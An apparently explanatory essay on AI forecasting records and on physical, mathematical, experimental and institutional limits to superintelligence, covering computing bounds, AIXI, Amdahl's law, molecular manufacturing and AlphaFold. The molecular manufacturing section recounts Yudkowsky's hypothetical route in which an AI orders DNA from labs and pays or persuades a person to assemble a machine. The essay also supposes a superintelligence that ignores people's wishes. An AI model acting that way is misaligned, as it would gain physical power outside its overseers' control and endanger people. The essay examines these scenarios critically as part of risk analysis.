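Forecasts of AI progress have missed in both directions. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of exceeding 40. Seven weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. In November METR reported a time horizon of a working week, which is close to 40 hours and near the top of Cotra's range, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

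*AI 2027* overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025. It expected the best system to solve 85% of SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, by the end of August that year. The best score was 75%, as a commenter pointed out in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Another commenter noted that the scenario's steepest curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, and doubted that any model would reach it. No model did, and GPT-5.2, released that December, reached 66 minutes. But when a quantity doubles every four months, a forecast that is four times too high is only about eight months early, and the early Claude Mythos Preview reached three hours the following April.

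*METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were using a large share of their computation for reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. By November 2026 there was no sign of a slowdown.

Forecasts about more distant events are harder to score. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that AI researchers in one large survey gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform people at every task. A survey a year earlier had given 2060. Respondents to the later survey also expected the full automation of labour in 2116, which is odd because they expected machines to be better at every task 69 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues think the move towards earlier dates is more convincing because several methods show it. However,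 these forecasters all see the same news, and almost none of their long-range predictions have reached their target dates.

Nobody could have predicted AI systems' later scores on ARC-AGI-3 by extrapolating from their scores in March 2026. The test is a set of small puzzle games with no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. People can solve all the games, but the best AI systems scored under 1% when the test came out in March. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% on the same two setups, according to ARC Prize results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

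The setups differ mostly in what the model can remember. The official one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also keeps its private reasoning from one step to the next and summarises long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official setup. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes this low score partly to the official setup discarding the model's reasoning after each action. The software project Strands Agents reports that its own setup raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 99.95%.

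A low score is therefore only a minimum estimate of a model's ability. It shows what the model did with the tools it had, and the same model may do much more with better tools. A forecaster who used the standard scores to judge what these systems could never do would have been wrong within months.

The test's designers were also wrong to expect that AI systems would need many more moves than people, even once the systems could finish the games. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, because every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, which much of the world lacks.

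## The view that physics and mathematics set upper bounds

Estimates from below give little idea of where improvement would have to stop. Other writers look for things that no machine could do, however clever, which they can do without understanding how a superintelligence thinks. For example, if nothing can travel faster than light, a superintelligence can't send a message faster than light.

Physics limits how much a computer can calculate, and mathematics limits what calculation can achieve. Several researchers at DeepMind also use a mathematical definition of an ideal learner as an upper bound on intelligence.

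### The fastest possible kilogram

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could run if the laws of physics were its only limit (*Ultimate physical limits to computation*).

A computer performs an operation when some part of it changes into a clearly different state, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1. The Margolus–Levitin theorem, a result in quantum mechanics, gives the shortest time in which a system with a given average energy can make such a change. For a whole computer with energy E, Lloyd derives this limit:

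operations per second ≤ 2E / (πħ)

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.055 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. By Einstein's formula E = mc², one kilogram of matter contains 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the maximum is:

2 × 8.99 × 10¹⁶ / (3.14 × 1.055 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

Splitting a fixed supply of energy among more processors doesn't raise their total speed, because each of a million processors would get a millionth of the energy and run at a millionth of the speed.

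Nobody is likely to build this machine. It would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion. Its memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees, holding about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the whole output of the Sun. Lloyd also estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing about one bit per atom could perform at most about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, some fifty billion times fewer than this machine.

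Physicists don't agree on the exact limit on computing speed. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's maximum by a factor of a thousand for a computer that works in parallel, and by a factor of a billion for one that works a step at a time. For ordinary matter the correction is small, lowering the limit from 10⁴⁰ operations per second to about 10³⁹. But Stephen Jordan argued in 2017 that energy alone sets no limit on speed, and that physicists also have to assume limits on how densely a computer can pack information and how fast it can move it.

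### The energy needed to erase a bit

Heat is a more practical problem. When a computer erases a bit, it sets the bit to 0 whatever its value was before. The lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum:

energy per erased bit ≥ k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, T is the temperature above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, or about 300 degrees above absolute zero, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, which would pay for:

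3.8 × 10²⁶ / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second

A colder computer could erase more bits with the same energy, but it would need an enormous surface to radiate its heat away, because cold objects radiate very little. Sandberg calculates that the best shell around the Sun for erasing bits, if cooled only by its own radiation, would be six degrees above absolute zero. It would allow about 27 times the room-temperature figure for erasures. But its radius would be 629 light-hours, and Sandberg thinks it would take far too much material.

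### Brains, planets and stars

Dividing these totals by the computing power of a human brain would give a sense of their size, but estimates of that power vary widely. Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* cites one estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, based on a piece of the retina, and another of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷, based on the number of connections between neurons and how often they fire. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (sums or multiplications of decimal numbers) per second would be enough to match what a brain does.

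Estimates for star-sized computers vary even more. In *Matrioshka Brain*, Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) estimate that such a machine would be 9 × 10¹⁸ times as fast as the fastest supercomputer of the day, or about 10³⁶ floating-point operations per second. That supercomputer used about 15 megawatts, so this many copies of it would use about a third of the Sun's power. Bradbury's comparison of a Matrioshka brain with all human minds gives a higher figure, 6 × 10³⁹ to 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations per second, if six billion people each perform 10¹⁵. Bostrom also cites Bradbury's figure of 10⁴² for a computer with the mass of a large planet.

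Sandberg's totals are higher still, at 10⁴⁹ operations per second for a diamond-like sphere 9,000 kilometres in radius and 10⁵¹ for a swarm of machines around the Sun. These totals don't follow from the stated assumptions. Sandberg builds the sphere from processing units 0.3 millimetres wide that each take a trillion steps per second. He counts 5 × 10³⁷ of them, but even a sphere with no wiring would have room for only about 10³². With the wiring Sandberg describes, it would hold 5 × 10²⁸ units and perform 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations per second. The units in the swarm would weigh about fifty times as much as the Sun, and the material available outside the Sun would make enough units for about 10⁴⁵ operations per second. Sandberg adds that each unit would probably contain many processors, so the count could be up to a trillion times too low, and none of these totals is reliable to within a factor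 of a trillion.

| Computer | Rate per second | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁵ | floating-point operations |
| Star-sized computer with 2017 technology | 10³⁶ | floating-point operations |
| Matrioshka brain, from the comparison with human minds | 6 × 10³⁹ to 6 × 10⁴⁰ | operations of a brain |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | changes to single bits |
| The Sun's output at room temperature | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | erased bits |
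| One kilogram turned entirely into energy | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | changes to single bits |

The rows measure different things. A single floating-point multiplication takes thousands of changes to individual bits, and Landauer's limit applies only to the information that a computer erases. A real brain uses about 20 watts, enough at body temperature for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. If we divide the Sun's erasures by this number, the Sun could power only about 2 × 10²⁵ brains. If we divide them by 10¹⁵ instead, the Sun could apparently power 10³² brains, which is several million times as many, because this calculation treats an erased bit as a whole multiplication.

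### Computing without erasing

Landauer showed that his limit applies only to operations in which a computer loses information. The mathematician John von Neumann had guessed that it applied to every operation.

The operation AND gives 1 if both its inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 0. Somebody who sees only a 0 cannot tell which of three possible pairs of inputs produced it, so information has been lost. A computer can avoid this loss by keeping both inputs and adding a third bit, which starts at 0 and flips only if both inputs are 1. The third bit then holds the same answer as AND, and repeating the operation returns it to 0.

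Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation in this reversible way. It copies out the answer and then runs backwards to clear its intermediate results, which takes somewhat more time and memory. Lloyd reports that engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones.

Correcting errors still uses energy, because it turns many possible wrong states into one right state. Interacting with the outside world also uses energy, because a computer that has taken a measurement can't reverse the outside world to clear the measurement from memory. A high energy barrier between 0 and 1 can keep heat from causing errors. The chance that heat pushes a bit over the barrier is proportional to e^(−B/kT), where B is the barrier's height. With a barrier of 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about the strength of a molecular bond, this factor is one in 30 billion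 at room temperature but one in 20 at about 2,100°C.

Reversible computers also waste less energy when they run slowly. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers a reversible computer that is made of quantum dots (tiny specks of semiconductor) and loses heat only from its surface. At full speed it would melt if its radius were more than about 470 metres. At 3% of full speed it would produce a thousandth of the heat per cubic metre, so its radius could be a thousand times larger and its volume a billion times larger. It would then perform about 30 million times as many operations in total.

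Sandberg's planet-sized sphere would depend almost entirely on reversible operations. It would run at four degrees above absolute zero and could radiate enough heat for 2.6 × 10³² erasures per second. With the corrected total of 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations, it could erase a bit in only one operation out of about 200 million. The figure of 10⁴⁷ for the Sun therefore limits only erasures, and a sufficiently reversible computer could perform many more operations than that.

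### Waiting for signals

Signal delays in a Jupiter brain would also limit its speed whenever its distant parts had to work together. A planet-sized computer whose distant parts had to exchange signals at every step could take only about 25 steps per second. For such a computer to take a billion steps per second, its radius could be no more than about 15 centimetres.

This matters most for calculations in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose a calculation requires a million such steps, and a signal has to cross the computer for each. Lloyd's one-litre computer could finish in a third of a millisecond. Sandberg's sphere would take about 17 hours. The swarm around the Sun, where the average delay is 11 minutes, would take 21 years.

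Sandberg suggests organising a very large computer as a hierarchy, in which small groups of processors work quickly on their own and slower levels coordinate them. The human brain works somewhat like this, since its lower levels handle most perception and movement before a person is conscious of them. A mind that thought at normal human speed could stretch over about 30,000 kilometres before signal delays slowed it down. But a hierarchy only helps if the computer can divide the work. A star-sized machine would be very good at testing a trillion separate designs for a molecule, though it might be slower than a desktop computer at a long calculation in which every step needed information from the far side of the machine.

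### What no program can work out

Mathematical limits would apply to a computer even if it had unlimited energy and perfect cooling. The best known is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a program called H could always predict this correctly.
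2. Somebody could then write a program called D, which reads the text of any program and asks H whether that program would stop if it read its own text. If H predicts that it would stop, D runs for ever. If H predicts that it would not, D stops.
3. Now let D read its own text. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs for ever, and if H predicts that D will run for ever, D stops.
4. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

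Kurt Gödel had already proved a related limit. If a set of axioms is consistent, covers basic arithmetic, and can be listed by a program, then some true statements about arithmetic cannot be proved from it.

A superintelligence could not get around either theorem, but they would limit it less than this may suggest. Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. People can still answer the question for particular programs, such as one that counts down from ten and then stops. No one has shown that curing a disease or designing a better engine requires a general solution to the halting problem.

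Real computers also have limited memory, so each must eventually stop or return to a state it has been in before. An observer could find out which by waiting, but the wait might be very long. A machine with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible states. A one-kilogram computer running at Lloyd's limit would need about 10³² years to go through them all.

### Worst cases and typical cases

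Computational complexity is the study of how fast the resources needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets bigger. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 61 cities has about 4 × 10⁸¹ routes to choose from. If Lloyd's computer checked one route per operation, checking them all would take more than 10²³ years. Yet in 2006 researchers using ordinary computers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. Their program could reject vast numbers of routes without checking each one.

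Complexity theorists usually study the worst case. As far as anyone knows, every method for the traveling salesman problem takes impractically long on some maps, but the maps people care about may be much easier. Genewein and colleagues point out that practical methods, especially approximate ones, often need far less computation than the worst case. An approximate answer can be good enough for a delivery company, which rarely minds a route 1% longer than the shortest one.

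Some worst-case limits are also conjectures. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a standard type of logic puzzle grows exponentially with n, the number of true-or-false variables. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI produced candidate refutations of the hypothesis in 2026. If the time grew as 2^√n instead of 2ⁿ, a puzzle with 400 variables would take about a million steps instead of 10¹²⁰. A forecaster who had treated the hypothesis as a law of nature would then have underestimated what a computer could solve.

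Even a firm limit on one method may leave other ways to reach the same goal. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A computer running at room temperature on the Sun's whole output, and erasing one bit per guess, would need around 10²² years to try them all. But a quantum computer could search them in roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys. An attacker might also find a flaw in the encryption or persuade somebody to hand over the key.

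### Chaos and the value of precision

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small error in measuring the present state grows exponentially. If the error doubles at regular intervals, the useful length of a forecast is:

forecast length = doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable error / starting error)

Suppose the starting error is a thousandth of what a forecaster can accept. It will become too large after log₂(1,000), or about ten, doublings. If new instruments make the measurements a thousand times more precise, the starting error is a millionth of the acceptable error, and the forecast lasts for log₂(1,000,000), or about twenty, doublings. Each thousandfold improvement in precision adds only about ten doubling times.

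More precise measurements extend some forecasts much further than others, depending on how quickly errors grow. If errors in a weather forecast double every day and a half, a roughly thousandfold improvement in precision, or ten doublings, would extend the forecast by about two weeks. In practice the gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster. Errors in the positions of the planets take several million years to double, so the same improvement would extend an astronomer's forecast by tens of millions of years.

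A superintelligence could not overcome this limit by reasoning, because it would lack information about the world that calculation cannot supply. But it might not need the forecast. Averages are often predictable when details are not, which is why people can be sure that July in London will be warmer than January. An agent that can act can also correct errors as they appear, as a driver does when keeping a car in its lane on a windy day without predicting the gusts. Genewein and colleagues treat imprecise measurement as a limit on control as well as prediction, but correcting a car's course every second requires far less precision than predicting its path for an hour.

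### The best possible learner

All these limits concern particular resources or problems. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both now at Google DeepMind, tried to measure intelligence in general. In 2007 they defined an agent's score as its average performance in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

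The symbols have these meanings:

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the Legg–Hutter score.
- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, which determines what the agent observes and how much reward it receives for its actions.
- E is the set of all computable environments.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
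- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. A perfect result in the simpler environment therefore adds as much to the score as perfect results in 1,024 of the more complex ones.

AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier, is the agent with the highest possible score. It chooses each action in four steps:

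1. It considers every computable environment that could have produced what it has observed so far.
2. It gives each a probability, which starts out higher for shorter programs and changes with the evidence.
3. It works out the expected total reward of every possible plan, averaged over these environments.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

For example, a 10-bit explanation starts out four times as probable as a 12-bit one. If AIXI then observes something that the longer explanation predicted with certainty and the shorter one gave a one-in-eight chance, the longer explanation becomes twice as probable as the shorter one. AIXI also experiments without special instructions. It tries an unfamiliar action when it expects the information to bring more reward later, and stops when it has learned enough.

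Hutter proved that no agent can have a higher average reward than AIXI under this weighting, but AIXI need not be the best agent in every environment. If reward lies behind one of two identical doors and a pit behind the other, AIXI may fall into the pit, while an unintelligent agent that always turns left may get the reward. A program written for one job may also do that job better than AIXI.

The result for prediction is stronger. AIXI predicts by a method invented by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who showed that it makes few mistakes in total. If a program n bits long generates a sequence of bits, the method's expected squared errors in predicting that sequence add up to at most about 0.35n, even if the sequence never ends. According to Genewein and colleagues, no method learns more from the same data on average over all computable environments.

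### An ideal that nobody can run

No computer can run AIXI. To find the shortest program that fits its observations, AIXI would have to determine which programs eventually produce an answer, and the halting problem makes that impossible. Some programs can approximate AIXI more closely as they use more computation, but the simplest of them are far too slow to be practical. There are about 3 × 10⁶⁰ programs of up to 200 bits, the length of 25 typed characters. Lloyd's fastest possible one-kilogram computer would need about 190 years to run each of them for a single step. Every extra bit of length would double the time, so programs of up to 210 bits would take about 190,000 years.

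One of the more practical approximations of AIXI, from 2011, learned to play noughts and crosses and a simple version of Pac-Man. Genewein and colleagues also argue that training a language model on very large amounts of text resembles AIXI's method of prediction, carried out with limited computing power. They see this as some reason to think that today's methods could lead to superintelligence without meeting a theoretical barrier, though they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

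The proof that AIXI has the highest score is less informative than it sounds, because Legg and Hutter based the score on the same weighting that AIXI uses to choose its actions, which guaranteed that AIXI would come top. The weighting also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Translating between two languages might take an extra 100 bits, which could change the weight of an environment by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Mathematicians often ignore such a constant because it matters less as programs get longer, but Genewein and colleagues accept that it may matter in practice.

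AIXI is also not part of the environments it models. It can model only computable environments, and since it is not computable itself, it can't represent itself as a machine that somebody might damage or switch off. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses this limitation and the presence of other such agents. A real superintelligence, however, would run on hardware in the world from the start.

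Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not tell engineers how to build an engine. It does let them calculate the greatest possible efficiency from the temperatures at which an engine takes in and gives off heat, and see how close their engine comes. But nobody can calculate AIXI's score, or a person's, or that of any system with broad abilities. We know that a person and any superintelligence would both score below AIXI, but we don't know how far below, or how far apart they would be. A machine could score very close to a human and still transform the world, or score far above a human because it does better in simple environments that nobody cares about.

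### The question about ageing

Genewein and colleagues list six limits on superintelligence in a table: fundamental physics, the time that experiments take, the difficulty of rearranging matter, ignorance and imprecise measurement, computational complexity, and logic. In the caption, they concede that these limits "do not easily allow for making predictions" about particular abilities. Their examples are curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain, and restoring the pre-industrial climate and wildlife.

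Ageing is a good test of this approach. No known law of physics requires animals to age. Hydra, small freshwater animals, show no rise in death rate with age in the laboratory. But people are much more complicated than hydra, and it doesn't follow that anyone could stop a person from ageing.

Computing power is another possible limit. A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. Suppose a computer simulated each of them in steps of a millionth of a billionth of a second, and needed a thousand operations per atom per step. Simulating an 80-year life would then take about 2 × 10⁵⁵ operations. A computer that used the Sun's whole output and erased one bit per operation could finish in four or five years. This calculation is crude because it leaves out most quantum effects, and nobody could measure the starting positions of all the atoms. Doctors might also find a treatment with a tiny fraction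 of that computation. Nobody knows how much computation a cure requires, so we can't use the physical limit to judge whether one could be found.

The bounds are most useful against extreme claims. They rule out a machine that solves the halting problem, and they make an hour-by-hour forecast of next year's weather hopeless. If known physics is right, they also mean that computing power on a fixed supply of matter and energy cannot grow indefinitely. Bostrom adds that even this limit is less certain than a lower bound, because physicists do not yet have a complete theory and undiscovered physics might allow more computation. A lower bound needs only mechanisms that people already understand.

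Most disputed claims about superintelligence concern abilities far below these limits. Researchers trying to cure ageing would run short of knowledge about cells, and of time to test treatments on people, long before they reached Lloyd's limit.

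## The view that experiments, materials and institutions set the limits

Some writers accept that machines will become far more intelligent than people but doubt that their power will grow as much. The philosopher Max More argued this in 1998, when Hanson invited him to comment on Vinge's essay. He said that a machine would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, however fast it could think, and would need money and the help of people who think at ordinary speed. A system that already had plenty of intelligence might therefore gain little from having more.

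### Fast minds in slow surroundings

Max More expected a few very fast minds to make little difference to the world. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which millions of them working together would bring "impressively swift improvements" but no sudden break with the past. He thought a superintelligence would join the existing economy and mostly have to work at the pace of the organisations around it. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity clearly rose, because they first had to reorganise their work.

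The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford compared these delays to friction. Equations that leave friction out sometimes give an infinite answer, and adding a term for it makes the answer finite.

Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of limit, called Amdahl's law. If waiting takes up a share w of a project's time, and a machine does all the rest s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

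Suppose a project takes ten years, with four spent waiting for experiments and six spent thinking. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than the human researchers would finish in just over four years. One that thinks a million times faster would save only about two more days. But if waiting took up 1% of the ten years, the first machine would finish in about 40 days.

The result therefore depends mostly on w, which More did not estimate. The formula also treats the waiting as fixed, although a cleverer researcher might find a quicker experiment or manage without one. More himself allowed that physical changes might not take long if advanced nanotechnology and robots arrived before the superintelligence.

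### AI as a normal technology

The best-known recent version of the argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They distinguish the invention of new methods, the development of products, people's decisions to use them, and the slower changes in organisations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

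In his slides on the essay, Narayanan compares AI to the electric motor. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. They got most of the benefit decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Narayanan also cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan doubts that this is because radiologists still beat AI at some particular skill.

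Narayanan and Kapoor think the important quantity is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are far more powerful than prehistoric hunters, whose brains were much the same, because they have better tools and more knowledge. This is a strong argument against treating intelligence as a single quantity that produces everything else. But chimpanzees lived in the same world and built none of those tools, so a difference in brains has mattered a great deal at least once.

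*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains why its two authors pay little attention to self-improving AI. They argue that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by changing its own design. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. More intelligence would not obviously help, since the people involved already know the equipment is old. In a footnote, the authors concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve self-improvement.

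The view had changed little by November 2026, despite great advances in AI, because it never depended on AI progress stalling. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but human and organisational change to set the pace. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Their example is medicine, where AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to ask next whether the trials could be sped up, for instance by testing some drugs in computer simulations.

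Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine illustrates this view. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and American government researchers settled on a design two days later. American regulators authorised the vaccine 340 days after that. A superintelligence that produced the same design instantly would have saved two days, and even the two-day design relied on years of laboratory work with related viruses. Developing a vaccine usually takes about ten years. It was faster this time because companies overlapped the stages of testing and governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

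Better thinking could also produce more drugs without shortening any trial. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If half succeeded instead, companies would get five times as many drugs from the same number of trials, though each drug would still take as long to reach patients.

The institutional part of the argument has a large gap, which its supporters acknowledge. Kapoor and Narayanan write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. A thief can use an AI system against a bank without the kind of approval a hospital needs before using one on patients. A superintelligence that ignored people's wishes wouldn't need approval either. It would still need experiments and materials, so these limits apply more generally than laws and customs.

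The philosopher Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to this kind of scepticism but thinks people expect too much of it. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he says that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive. In his view, they show at most that progress will be slower, more uneven and more gradual than believers in imminent superintelligence expect, not that AI is developing in a different direction. Slower progress would not refute claims about what a superintelligence could eventually do, such as find a cure for a disease, even if the cure arrived in 2070 instead of 2035.

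Williams also cites the forecasting record. In a 2022 tournament, a group of forecasters with excellent track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. But that forecast was about ability, which Kapoor and colleagues now also expect to grow quickly. Both sides cite Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026. Williams says it has held up surprisingly well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about the technology, but say that Kokotajlo mostly predicted the wrong direction for its effects on society and has conceded this. One scenario is weak evidence, but it suggests that people can be right about AI's abilities and still misjudge their effects on society.

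### Molecular manufacturing as a test case

Cotra, whom Epoch AI quotes, expects a large population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies such as molecular manufacturing within a year or two. If they did, most of the delays that More described would disappear, because the agents could make their own equipment almost at will. People have argued for decades about whether molecular manufacturing is possible, so it is a good example for examining which obstacles thinking could remove.

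The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed in 1981 that people could design proteins as the first parts of molecular machines. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he described a much more advanced stage, in which a stiff arm in a vacuum would press reactive fragments of molecules onto an object, one after another. The arm's height would be about a thousandth of the width of a human hair, and many such arms would work in parallel.

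Heat makes an arm that small shake, which could put a fragment in the wrong place. Drexler's solution was to make the arm stiff. The likelihood that its tip is a distance d off target, compared with being exactly on target, is:

relative likelihood = e^(−S × d² / 2kT)

S is the arm's stiffness, and k and T mean the same as in Landauer's formula. If the stiffness is 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, and d is the length of a bond between two carbon atoms (about 0.154 billionths of a metre), the relative likelihood is about 4 in ten trillion. For an arm a tenth as stiff, it is about 6%, which would ruin almost anything the arm built. This is why Drexler wanted to use diamond-like materials rather than floppy ones such as most proteins.

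Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, objected in *Scientific American* in 2001 that an assembler would need many fingers to control a chemical reaction, because the reaction involves all the atoms near the new bond. Since the fingers would also be made of atoms, he argued, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held. He also calculated that one assembler forming a billion bonds per second would need 19 million years to make about an ounce of material.

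The last figure is correct, but as Smalley recognised, it matters only if the assemblers can't copy themselves. Fifty doublings would turn one assembler into about a million billion, and together they would finish in under a second.

Drexler and Smalley argued again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, assemble molecules without them. Smalley answered that ribosomes and similar biological machines need water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his machines would work without water, by positioning reactive molecules mechanically. Smalley thought pushing molecules together would rarely produce the intended reaction.

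A later experiment showed that the problem of sticky fingers doesn't rule out every operation of this kind. In 2003 Japanese researchers used the tip of a microscope to pull a chosen silicon atom out of a surface and put another back, with mechanical force alone. But the tip belonged to a large laboratory instrument and worked at about −195°C, and moving one kind of atom is far simpler than building a machine. In 2006 a review by the US National Academies concluded that the speed, error rates and range of products of such manufacturing could not be reliably predicted, and recommended experiments.

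Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect a superintelligence to get through this work quickly because they think design is the hard part. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that if people acquired nanotechnology without superintelligence, the huge problems of designing complex machines would delay its use by several years. Yudkowsky described a possible route in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008):

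1. An AI works out how proteins fold and designs some that will assemble into a simple machine.
2. It emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order.
3. It pays or persuades somebody to mix the contents of the vials when they arrive.
4. The resulting machine follows instructions, perhaps sent as sound through the beaker, and builds a better machine.

Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week after the AI solved protein folding. He noted that some laboratories advertised delivery in 72 hours. A week would leave time for only two such orders, so nearly every design would have to work the first time.

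Technical critics say the obstacles go well beyond design. The physicist Richard Jones has argued that the surfaces of tiny diamond parts might rearrange into other shapes, and that nobody has shown a practical route from present tools to Drexler's machines. In 2008 Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who support the idea, published designs for nine molecular tools for building with diamond. They had used more than 100,000 hours of processor time to calculate 65 reaction sequences, but nobody had built the full set of tools.

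Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who had criticised such plans in detail, won public funding the same year to test some of them. His group managed to flip pairs of silicon atoms between two positions by force alone, but did not get as far as building anything from diamond. One difficulty was that experimenters often did not know how the atoms at the end of a microscope tip were arranged, and the arrangement could change when the tip touched the surface. A superintelligence would still have to take measurements, though it might interpret them far better than Moriarty's group could.

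Simpler molecular machines exist. In 2013 chemists at Manchester reported a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a track and joins amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in a set order. It took about twelve hours to form each bond, while a ribosome can form around twenty a second. By December 2026 nobody had built an assembler like the ones in *Nanosystems*. Supporters can fairly reply that few laboratories have tried, so 34 years without an assembler is weak evidence that one can't be built, though it is better evidence that most of the work remains after a detailed design is on paper.

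### What proteins show about thinking and experiment

Yudkowsky's first step has partly happened. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for fifty years biologists could rarely predict the shape from the chain. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. MIRI cites protein folding as a field in which AI spent little or no time at the level of the best human professionals before passing them.

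AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had published since the 1970s. Replacing them would cost about $17 billion, at a common estimate of roughly $100,000 each. This supports the view that intelligence needs experimental results to work from. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, but it had the exact rules and could play itself millions of times. Biologists have no equally quick and exact way to find out what a protein does.

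Yet human experts could not make such predictions from the same structures. Better thinking got far more out of existing experiments than anyone had before. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for about 200 million proteins. Laboratories were adding around 14,000 structures a year, so measuring them all would have taken more than 14,000 years. Some of the predictions are unreliable, but for most purposes biologists now have an alternative to running an experiment or guessing.

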